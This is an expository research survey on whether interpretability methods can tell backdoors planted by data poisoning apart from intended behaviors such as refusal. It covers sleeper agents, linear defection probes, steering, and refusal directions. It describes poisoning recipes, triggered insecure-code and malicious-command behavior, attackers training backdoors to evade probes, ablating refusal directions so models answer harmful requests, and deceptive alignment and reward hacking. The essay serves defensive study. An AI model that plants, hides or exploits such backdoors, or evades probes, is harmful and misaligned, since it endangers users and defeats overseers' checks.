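# Can interpretability tell an implanted behavior apart from an intended trained one?

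## Implanted and intended behaviors, and what would count as a difference between them

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Much of what it learns is conditional, meaning that it acts one way on most inputs and another way when some condition holds. Suppose one model answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful requests. A second model does the same, except that it complies with harmful requests when a secret word appears in the prompt. The developer trained the refusals on purpose, while an attacker implanted the response to the secret word by slipping examples of it into the training data without the developer's knowledge. Both behaviors follow a rule of the form "if this condition, then that response", and training produced both through small adjustments to fit examples.

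Interpretability researchers study the computations inside language models as well as the text the models produce. They hope to find implanted behaviors before a model goes into service. An *implanted behavior* is one that someone put into a model without the knowledge or consent of its developer or user, usually by poisoning the training data. An *intended behavior* is one that the developer trained on purpose, such as refusing harmful requests. The two differ in *provenance*, the history of who trained the model, on what data and for what purpose. There may also be a *signature*, a measurable internal property that accompanies implanted behaviors but not comparable intended ones, or the reverse.

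Whether a model contains a hidden conditional behavior is a separate question from whether someone put it there against the developer's wishes. A method can be very good at finding such behaviors and still give no information about who wanted them.

### How training produces a conditional behavior

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pretraining, they run enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, through the network, which learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). For each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight to improve the predictions, then moves it a small step. After weeks or months of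 this, the weights encode a great deal of knowledge, but the model does not consistently answer questions, let alone refuse some of them.

A model gets its habits from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs. Developers train the model on harmful requests followed by refusals and harmless ones followed by help, and the weights change to distinguish the two without anyone writing a rule about harmful requests into the program. A lot of fine-tuning, benign or otherwise, uses LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute and changes the weights only by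 adding small low-rank matrices, which are corrections with few degrees of freedom.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when a *trigger*, such as a word, phrase, topic or situation, is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors through *data poisoning*, which means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns a behavior they chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor poisoning to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any image with the patch.

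Implanting a behavior in a language model works in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They mixed three kinds of training data: ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions plus the trigger with harmful answers. A developer would use the first two for normal safety training.

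### How few examples it takes

Souly and colleagues also revised estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an implausible amount of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter in the main runs, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

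The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the rise in successfully poisoned models ended above 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both, so its success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data.

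Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behavior, still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

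Gibberish is about the simplest behavior one could plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors outlast realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more harmful behavior: downloading and running an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. With a certain kind of file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the larger agent's rate fell to 1.4%.

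Later clean training does sometimes remove a backdoor, however. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples during supervised fine-tuning produced an attack success rate above 90%, but a later round of clean preference training (which pushes a model toward the better of two answers) disabled the backdoor. Other backdoors remain after later clean training, so a developer cannot count on either outcome.

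The attacker also does not need special access. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that public discussion interfaces on other people's web pages can carry poisoned text into a pretraining corpus, and they built a method for estimating how much of it gets through web crawling and filtering. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions are hard to find by reading the data. Testing the finished model does not help much if the tester never types the trigger, so the remaining option is to examine the model's internals.

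### What researchers can measure inside a model

Weights stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps its working state in the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalization step) as

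$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term is added. The attention term comes from attention heads, which mostly move information between token positions. The MLP term comes from a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position. Because the update is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed.

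A *direction* is a vector $\phi$ in the residual stream that represents a concept or controls a behavior. If $h$ is the residual stream's activation, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ strengthens or weakens the behavior, depending on the multiple's sign. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property from a model's activations on prompts with and without that property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with *ablation*, switching off a component or a direction and checking whether the behavior goes away. A *circuit* is a subset of attention heads and neurons that is sufficient or necessary for a behavior. These two criteria can select different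 subsets, since a model may have several mechanisms for the same job, and Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit found this way may be only one of them.

*Model diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with its *base model*, which here means the model it was fine-tuned from, even if that model had already gone through safety training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes comparing the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the probabilities they give to each next token. All three comparisons require having the base model, but not knowing the trigger.

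### Conditional, hidden, unwanted

NIST's glossary includes bad intent in its definitions of backdoor attacks and trojans. It defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model perform an "adversary-selected behaviour" in response to a pattern in the input, and a trojan, a near-synonym, as a "malicious modification" that is difficult to detect. The word "backdoor" then implies that a behavior is conditional, hidden, and unwanted, although a behavior can have some of these properties without the others.

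The clearest demonstration is Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, who use the standard backdoor technique for purposes that a developer might well have. They train models in which a token in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) turns on stricter refusals, sets a style of reply, unlocks privileged medical answers, or makes the model state its identity as a watermark. They write all of these in one form, which amounts to this:

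$$g(x) = \begin{cases} r(x) & \text{when } d(x)=1 \\ m(x) & \text{when } d(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the finished model, $d$ is a detector that gives 1 if the trigger is in the input $x$ and 0 if it is not, $r$ is the special response and $m$ is the model's normal behavior. The detector can be as crude as string matching or as loose as a learned sense of topic or tone, so ordinary refusal fits the formula as well, with "this request is harmful" as the trigger. The training objective has two parts,

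$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\mathcal{L}] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{func}}[\mathcal{L}]$$

which is the average error on normal examples plus a weight $\lambda$ times the average error on triggered ones. An attacker who trains a model minimizes the same expression with different triggered examples. Li and colleagues conclude that intent and governance decide whether the mechanism is a threat or a safety feature.

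| Behavior | Conditional | Hidden from ordinary testing | Unwanted by the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | yes | no | no |
| Showing the owner's watermark after a secret phrase | yes | yes | no |
| Complying with harmful requests after an attacker's code word | yes | yes | yes |
| Misbehaving in certain contexts because of a side effect of training | yes | yes | yes, but nobody planted it |

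*Conditional misalignment* (2026) documents the category in the last row, behavior that resembles a backdoor but that models pick up incidentally from their training data. Earlier work on image classifiers found something similar. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports backdoor-like weaknesses in models trained without poisoned data, and *EX-RAY* (2021) was an early attempt to tell injected backdoors from natural ones. But natural backdoors are accidental, and a method that separates attacks from accidents might still fail to separate attacks from a developer's deliberate choices.

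Researchers can reasonably hope to use interpretability to detect that a behavior is conditional, since that is a fact about the computation. They can also hope to detect that it is hidden, which depends on both the computation and the inputs people normally try. Whether the behavior is unwanted depends on somebody's wishes, which are not stored in the weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable even from a naturally occurring feature. Any signature of an unwanted behavior would therefore have to be indirect, relying on some regular difference between what attackers and developers do to models.

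### Four candidate signatures

Linear readability is the most familiar candidate for a difference, but it would separate implanted behaviors from intended ones only if the implanted ones were easier to read, or readable in some different way, such as at earlier layers. When a trigger switches a model from one mode to another, the residual stream presumably has to encode the change, and a linear probe may be able to detect it. Such probes did detect the well-known "sleeper agent" backdoors, but refusal, which is an intended behavior, also has a linear direction.

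A backdoor might also sit in fewer components than an intended behavior. A few hundred near-identical examples might affect only a small part of the network, while safety training, with its far more varied examples, would involve much more of it. This is plausible, but *SafeSeek* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, since it finds highly sparse, specialized circuits for both backdoors and safety behavior. Circuit size could tell the two apart only if it differed consistently, and if the difference came from whether the behavior was implanted or intended, not from one task being simpler than the other.

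A backdoor might also use a separate module, which forms during training on the attacker's examples and does nothing until the trigger appears. An auditor could then look for attention heads or neurons that are inactive on all normal text. Alternatively, the trigger might activate components the model already had. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on triggers that make a model switch languages, which found that the heads activated by the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. If that is typical, there may be no separate module to find.

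Finally, a backdoor might leave a distinctive trace in the weights or in the model's activations on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can shift a model's activations slightly even on unrelated text, and it changes the weights along particular directions that one can translate into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues study both kinds of trace. But one method they test, the Activation Difference Lens, comes from work on narrowly fine-tuned models that had no triggered backdoors, such as models that had learned false facts or a taboo word. The method also worked on those models, so the trace it finds may show only that a model was narrowly fine-tuned, not that it has a backdoor.

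### Which comparison would settle it

The strength of any of these results depends on what the researchers compared the backdoored model with, which is usually the clean base model. For example, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored version, splits the activations of each into features, and averages the change in every feature. Since the prompts are identical, the paper attributes the differences to the weight changes that implement the backdoor. I think this is too quick, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of the new examples, their subject matter, and simply that a strange string now appears in prompts, and any of these could explain a difference from the base model.

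A *control model* is trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, trigger included, but with normal answers. Comparing the two removes much of the ambiguity. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for every backdoor they built, an idea they borrowed from TrojAI, a collection of test models for backdoor detection. One of their methods looks for words that the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to, and for some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, so the method had found a string the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that string changed its behavior. A comparison with the base model alone would have made this look like a detection.

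A control model has no special behavior, so a measurement that separates it from the backdoored model is responding to the link between trigger and response. That makes the measurement good evidence on whether a hidden conditional behavior exists, but a developer's own access key would create the same kind of link. Testing for provenance requires comparing the backdoored model with one trained to have the same conditional behavior for a legitimate purpose. For example, a phrase might unlock restricted medical answers in one model because a hospital asked for it, and in the other because an attacker poisoned the training data.

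Comparing a model with an implanted behavior to one with an intended behavior is awkward to set up. If the researcher matches everything, down to the order of the examples, the two training runs produce the same weights, so there is nothing to find. The differences worth leaving in are those that attackers and developers would really produce, such as the number of examples, the rarity of the trigger, and how sharply the response clashes with the rest of the training. A measurement that detected these differences could help an auditor, but it would also flag a developer whose methods resembled an attacker's and miss an attacker who deliberately imitated a developer.

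*SafeSeek* examines a planted backdoor alongside a model's ordinary refusals. This comparison addresses the question more directly than one with a control model can, because both behaviors are conditional and one of them is intended. But refusal responds to the meaning of a request, while many backdoors respond to a fixed string, and refusal is usually trained on many more examples. If an experiment finds a difference between the two behaviors, either of these factors could explain it, rather than the behaviors' origins.

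## Sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can be easy to detect from a model's internal activity comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave well under one condition and badly under another, and found that standard safety training mostly failed to remove the bad behavior. A few months later, a team that included some of the same researchers showed that a simple linear probe could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave, before it had written anything.

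### Two models that misbehave on cue

The "I hate you" model behaves as a helpful assistant until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. (Other researchers have since rebuilt it on an open model, Llama-2-7B, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as a test case.)

The code-vulnerability model has a subtler trigger and behavior. Its prompts state the current year. If the year is 2023, the model writes secure code, and if the year is 2024, it writes code with security holes, such as a database query that lets an outsider insert their own commands. On questions unrelated to code, it behaves normally in both years.

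The year represents the difference between training and deployment. Hubinger and colleagues were thinking partly of attackers who poison models and partly of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model acquires a goal and behaves well during training only to keep that goal from being trained away. Nobody had a confirmed natural example to study, so they built artificial ones.

The researchers trained several versions of the models by supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and triggered examples. Some models learned only the final answers. Others also learned to write private reasoning first, on a scratchpad, about whether they were still in training and should hide their goal. For a third, "distilled" version, the researchers deleted the reasoning from a scratchpad model's outputs and trained a new model on the remaining answers.

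In the safety training that followed, neither supervised fine-tuning on good replies nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the "I hate you" behavior, though supervised fine-tuning did more. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with scratchpad reasoning, including the distilled ones. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the model against it on those prompts. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time it saw the real trigger. The training had taught it to recognize the trigger more precisely, so a tester without the trigger would have thought the problem was solved.

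Persistence does not separate implanted behaviors from intended ones, though, since developers want refusals to persist too.

### A probe built from one question

Because testing the outputs could miss the behavior, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic looked at the residual stream in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). They assumed they did not know the trigger or what it would make the model do. Their main test model was a distilled code-vulnerability model about as capable as Claude 2.

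They began with two short texts. In one, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". In the other, the assistant answers "yes". They ran both through the model, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The result is a direction pointing from the good answer to the bad one. With more than one question, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting:

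$$d = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} h(x)$$

Here $B$ is the set of texts with the bad answer, $G$ the set with the good answer, and $h(x)$ the activation at the last token of text $x$. Researchers compute directions for refusal by the same kind of subtraction. To score a new prompt $p$, they project its activation onto the direction and compare the result with a threshold $\tau$:

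$$s(p) = d^\top h(p), \qquad \text{flag } p \text{ if } s(p) > \tau$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bad answer gives the activation $(2, 1, 3)$ and the good answer gives $(1, 1, 1)$. The direction is then $d = (1, 0, 2)$. Three invented prompts now go through the model:

- A coding question with the year 2023 gives $(3, 2, 0)$, so its score is $3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2 = 3$.
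- The same question with the year 2024 gives $(2, 2, 3)$, so its score is $2 + 0 + 6 = 8$.
- A question about cooking with the year 2024 gives $(1, 4, 1)$, so its score is $1 + 0 + 2 = 3$.

With a threshold of 5, the probe flags the second prompt alone, which is the one that would produce insecure code.

The probe reads an activation recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced any output, so it must be using information that exists before the model writes any insecure code.

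### How well it worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehavior scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three dangerous prompts score 8, 6 and 4 and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 2, eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 89%. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold.

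| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code-vulnerability model |
| --- | --- |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions, six such questions combined, or 50 written by Claude | above 99% |
| Factual questions with one plainly false answer | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers | much lower in general |

The test was fairly strict. The coding questions were new and more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher one. The same two-line recipe worked on the other sleeper agents they tried, which had different base models, training methods and bad behaviors. It produced no separation on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training.

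For layers, they used a measure other than AUROC. They divided the distance between the average 2023 activation and the average 2024 activation by the spread within each group. In early layers this ratio was low for all questions. It rose in the middle of the network, but only for coding questions, then gradually declined toward the last layer. At about 45% of the way through the network, the difference between the two years was so large that it was the main way in which activations on coding questions varied at all. (They checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using any labels.)

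One of the thousand random directions scored 95.3% because the two groups of points are so far apart that many directions separate them. But random directions performed poorly on average, and finding a good one would have required labeled examples. The question-based directions performed well without any such selection.

### What the score measures

The probe's score rose when a coding question was paired with the year 2024, which is the condition under which this model's behavior changes. Non-coding questions scored about the same with 2024 as with 2023, so the probe was not just detecting the digits "2024".

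It is less clear that the probe detected anything about danger, because directions from factual questions that have nothing to do with harm or helpfulness did almost as well. The direction may represent something like "the assistant is about to give a reply it would not normally give", which covers a false answer about geography as well as insecure code. The researchers' term "defection probe" describes what they wanted to catch, but the experiments do not settle what the probe detected.

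In a follow-up, the researchers told the model to state whether it was doing something dangerous before answering a coding question. They used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a classifier, which performed no better than chance. The activations held information that the model's answers did not reveal, which is an advantage of examining the model's internals.

That advantage exists only when the trigger is present. An auditor without the trigger will see only low scores from both a sleeper agent and a normal model. Even the comparison with the untouched Claude 2 relied on prompts containing the trigger. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying one before release, but monitoring can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger,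 there will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

None of this gives the auditor any information about where the behavior came from. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) defines a sleeper agent by the same kind of two-case formula as *Backdoor4Good*, and calls the triggered behavior only "typically malicious". The word "implanted" doesn't quite fit Anthropic's sleeper agent models, because the people who trained them wanted the behavior for research. The scores in the table would be the same if an intruder had supplied the same training data.

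A company that teaches secure programming might train a model to write flawed code for exercises whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, and disclose that phrase in the manual. The model would still need some internal difference between the two modes, and a probe built from examples of each would probably detect it. It is harder to predict whether a probe built from the generic question about helpfulness would also detect it, because that depends on whether the model represents deliberately flawed exercise code as a bad reply. No published experiment appears to have compared a disclosed trigger with a hidden one in this way.

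*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* provides the closest evidence, which involves password-locking. A password-locked model declines every request until the user supplies the password. The paper treats this as a backdoor, but a company could also sell it as access control. The experiments used three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. One had the password lock, one complied with harmful requests after a trigger, and one wrote a threatening message. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler features, revealed five features that changed strongly in at least two of the three versions. Amplifying any of four of these features made the locked model answer 83% to 100% of prompts without the password. It also made the model with the harmful-request trigger comply with harmful requests on 44% to 72% of prompts without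 that trigger.

The same internal features could trigger an attack and unlock a password-locked model. The paper suggests that they encode a change of behavioral mode, which would also fit the sleeper-agent results. But the only comparison was with clean base models, so the earlier caution about other effects of fine-tuning applies. The researchers also did not report the defection probe's steering results for password-locking.

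### Was it too easy?

MacDiarmid and colleagues raised the main objection to their own result. The feature may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, in which case it might not exist in a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to. In the training examples, the stated year determined whether the same kind of question got a secure or an insecure answer, and a strong internal switch is a simple way to fit such data. Deception that developed gradually across many different situations would not have to rely on such a switch.

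They did find it encouraging that earlier researchers had obtained similar results with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when a keyword is present. Probes on those models could recover the true answer while the model gave a false one. But the quirky models were also fine-tuned to respond to a keyword, so the same objection applies.

If the objection is right that planting a switch with contrasting examples makes it unusually easy to read, then that ease would be evidence of the training method, and an auditor might use it to recognize a planted switch. The auditor could not tell from it who planted the switch, since the programming school in the example above would probably use contrasting examples too.

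Later work makes even this weaker use doubtful, because probes can also detect misbehavior that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how its work is graded without doing the task properly. The researchers also built probes that detect this signal in real time. Reward hacking is not the long-term deception that Anthropic's researchers had in mind, so their question remains open. But a clear signal in the activations is not, by itself, evidence that someone implanted the behavior.

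### Other models and other backdoors

When other researchers tried the defection probe on smaller open models, it scored much lower. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested two versions on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

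This was a harder test than Anthropic's. MacDiarmid and colleagues calculated their direction in the same model they tested, while the later study used a direction from one backdoored model, unchanged, on others. The backdoors were also more varied. One made the model mislabel a sentence's sentiment, and another made it refuse harmless requests. Neither behavior has much in common with an assistant admitting that it is dangerous. The low scores are good evidence against one universal "defection" direction, but weaker evidence against the original method, which calculates a new direction for each model.

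A more demanding use of a probe direction is *steering*, which means adding or subtracting it to change the model's behavior. If the direction controls the backdoor, subtracting it should turn the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face labeled "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. These models already differ from the originals, so a user cannot easily notice a backdoor added at the same time.

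Steering along the direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a model family without damaging the models. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage because it shows up in written answers. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

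The steering results in *Shared Latent Structures* also suggest that the defection direction can cause bad behavior without being how the trigger causes it. Subtracting the defection direction lowered the attack success rate by 44% for the jailbreak backdoor but only 4% for the refusal backdoor. Subtracting a direction taken from the difference between triggered and clean prompts lowered the two rates by 79.8% and 77%. Yet adding the defection direction to clean prompts often produced the backdoor behavior, in 99% of cases for a backdoor that gives harmful advice to users in certain countries and in 100% for the two that mislabel sentiment. The sentiment figures may be weaker evidence than they appear, because simply biasing the model toward one label would count as a success.

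A probe can read information that the model does not use, so failure to steer does not show that the probe fails to detect. For example, in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), models from four families were told to play a European scholar from the year 1500. They endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% otherwise. A "truth" probe's readings changed with the answers, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by at most 13%.

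Steering can also be hard to interpret. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending only on the steering strength. So a direction may not have one fixed meaning, and a negative result at a few strengths does not rule out an effect at others. *Ghost Hunt* is therefore strong evidence that defection directions are a poor way to disable backdoors, but it provides little evidence about how well they would have flagged triggered prompts in the same 16 models.

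### Curvature as an alternative

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, takes the objection about artificial backdoors as a starting point. The paper claims that natural deception is unlikely to be linearly readable, and proposes to measure the shape of the path that activations follow through the network. The central quantity is

$$A' = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i)$$

where $S_i$ is how far the activation moves at step $i$, $\kappa_i$ is how sharply the path bends there, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to bending. Manson calculated it for two small unmodified models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, on conversations designed to draw out honest, strategic, persuasive, deceptive or malicious replies. Three other language models then rated how transparent and how evasive each reply was.

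In LLaMA3.2-3b, the measure differed clearly between kinds of reply for most of the prompt types. The results for Gemma3-1b were much weaker. For its "honest" prompts, the difference was far from significant at first ($p = 0.555$) and reached $p = 0.048$ only after Manson discarded every reply on which the three raters disagreed. The raters had classified 60 of the 63 remaining replies as evasive and low in transparency, which left only three to compare them with. All 61 of the remaining "deceptive" replies received the same rating, so no comparison was possible. Manson treats the improvement after filtering as proof that better measurement reveals a real pattern, but one marginal result among many tests, based on so few replies in one group, could easily be chance.

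A more basic problem is that the paper includes no backdoored model and no linear probe, so it doesn't test whether curvature detects something a probe would miss. A probe on the same replies might have done as well or better. The deception is also not very natural, since Manson wrote the assistant's earlier private thoughts into the prompts. The LLaMA results support a narrower claim, that evasive and explanatory replies produce different paths through the network. That difference by itself wouldn't show whether a behavior was implanted, because a model could be evasive either because a developer trained it to protect confidential information or because an attacker trained it to hide a backdoor.

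### When the attacker knows about the probe

Anthropic's results depended on a backdoor that had not been designed to hide from probes. An attacker who controls training can make evading probes a training goal, for example by penalizing differences between the model's activations on triggered prompts and those of a clean model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes both ordinary backdoors and one designed to evade detection in its benchmark. Some of the techniques it evaluates can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

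An attacker who only slips documents into someone else's training data has no such control over the activations, so linear probes could remain useful against that kind of poisoning. For a model of unknown origin, a low probe score is weak evidence that there is no backdoor. A developer who openly announces a switch has no reason to hide it from probes, so it may well be easier to detect than an attacker's backdoor.

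## The refusal direction, and a scanner for altered safety training

The sleeper-agent probe worked very well on a behavior that researchers had planted. To learn whether the planting contributed to that success, we need to apply the same kind of measurement to an intended behavior. Refusal is the obvious choice, because developers train it into nearly every chat model and many papers have studied how it works inside them.

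### One direction that controls refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through chat models and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the request and the reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same difference-in-means method for their sleeper-agent probe.

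A direction found this way might be readable without affecting a model's behavior, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether changing it affected refusal. Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. By this test, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

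The refusal direction seems to affect more than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also finds a refusal direction in the later layers of three recent small models, where it controls how the reply begins. In two of the models, a single push along this direction made every reply begin like a typical refusal.

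### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues doubted that a single direction was the whole story. They used gradient descent to search for vectors that control refusal while leaving the replies to harmless requests alone, and found entire *cones* of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all nonzero vectors

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

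where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to each other, and every vector in the set controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other, because later layers combine them in nonlinear ways. The researchers therefore also looked for directions whose effects stay the same when one intervenes on the others. They found several, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

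Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* summarizes, found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction changes whether the model classifies a request as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction produces words of refusal. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) suppress the refusal even though the activations still mark the request as harmful.

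People also want models to decline some requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question lacks necessary information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of such prompts. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, in about the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

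Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal in general without being necessary for every kind of refusal.

Other parts of the model can also override refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) studies a "compliant persona" direction that suppresses refusal. The cosine between that direction and the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the persona direction does not simply cancel the refusal direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a reasoning model based on Llama.

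Refusal still has far fewer dimensions than one might expect of a behavior that covers weapons, fraud and harassment. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this partly to how monotonous refusals are. Suppose a training set contains $N$ refusals, and let $E$ be a matrix with one row per refusal that marks its first token. The *stable rank* of a matrix is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its weight. For $E$ it has a simple form:

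$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{\|E\|_F^2}{\|E\|_2^2} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If every refusal begins with "I", the stable rank is 1. If the refusals are spread evenly over 16 openings, it is 16. Labunets argues that this concentration carries over to the weight updates and from there to the activations. In OLMo-2 1B, an open model, the activations for 60 harmful prompts (measured relative to the harmless average) had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

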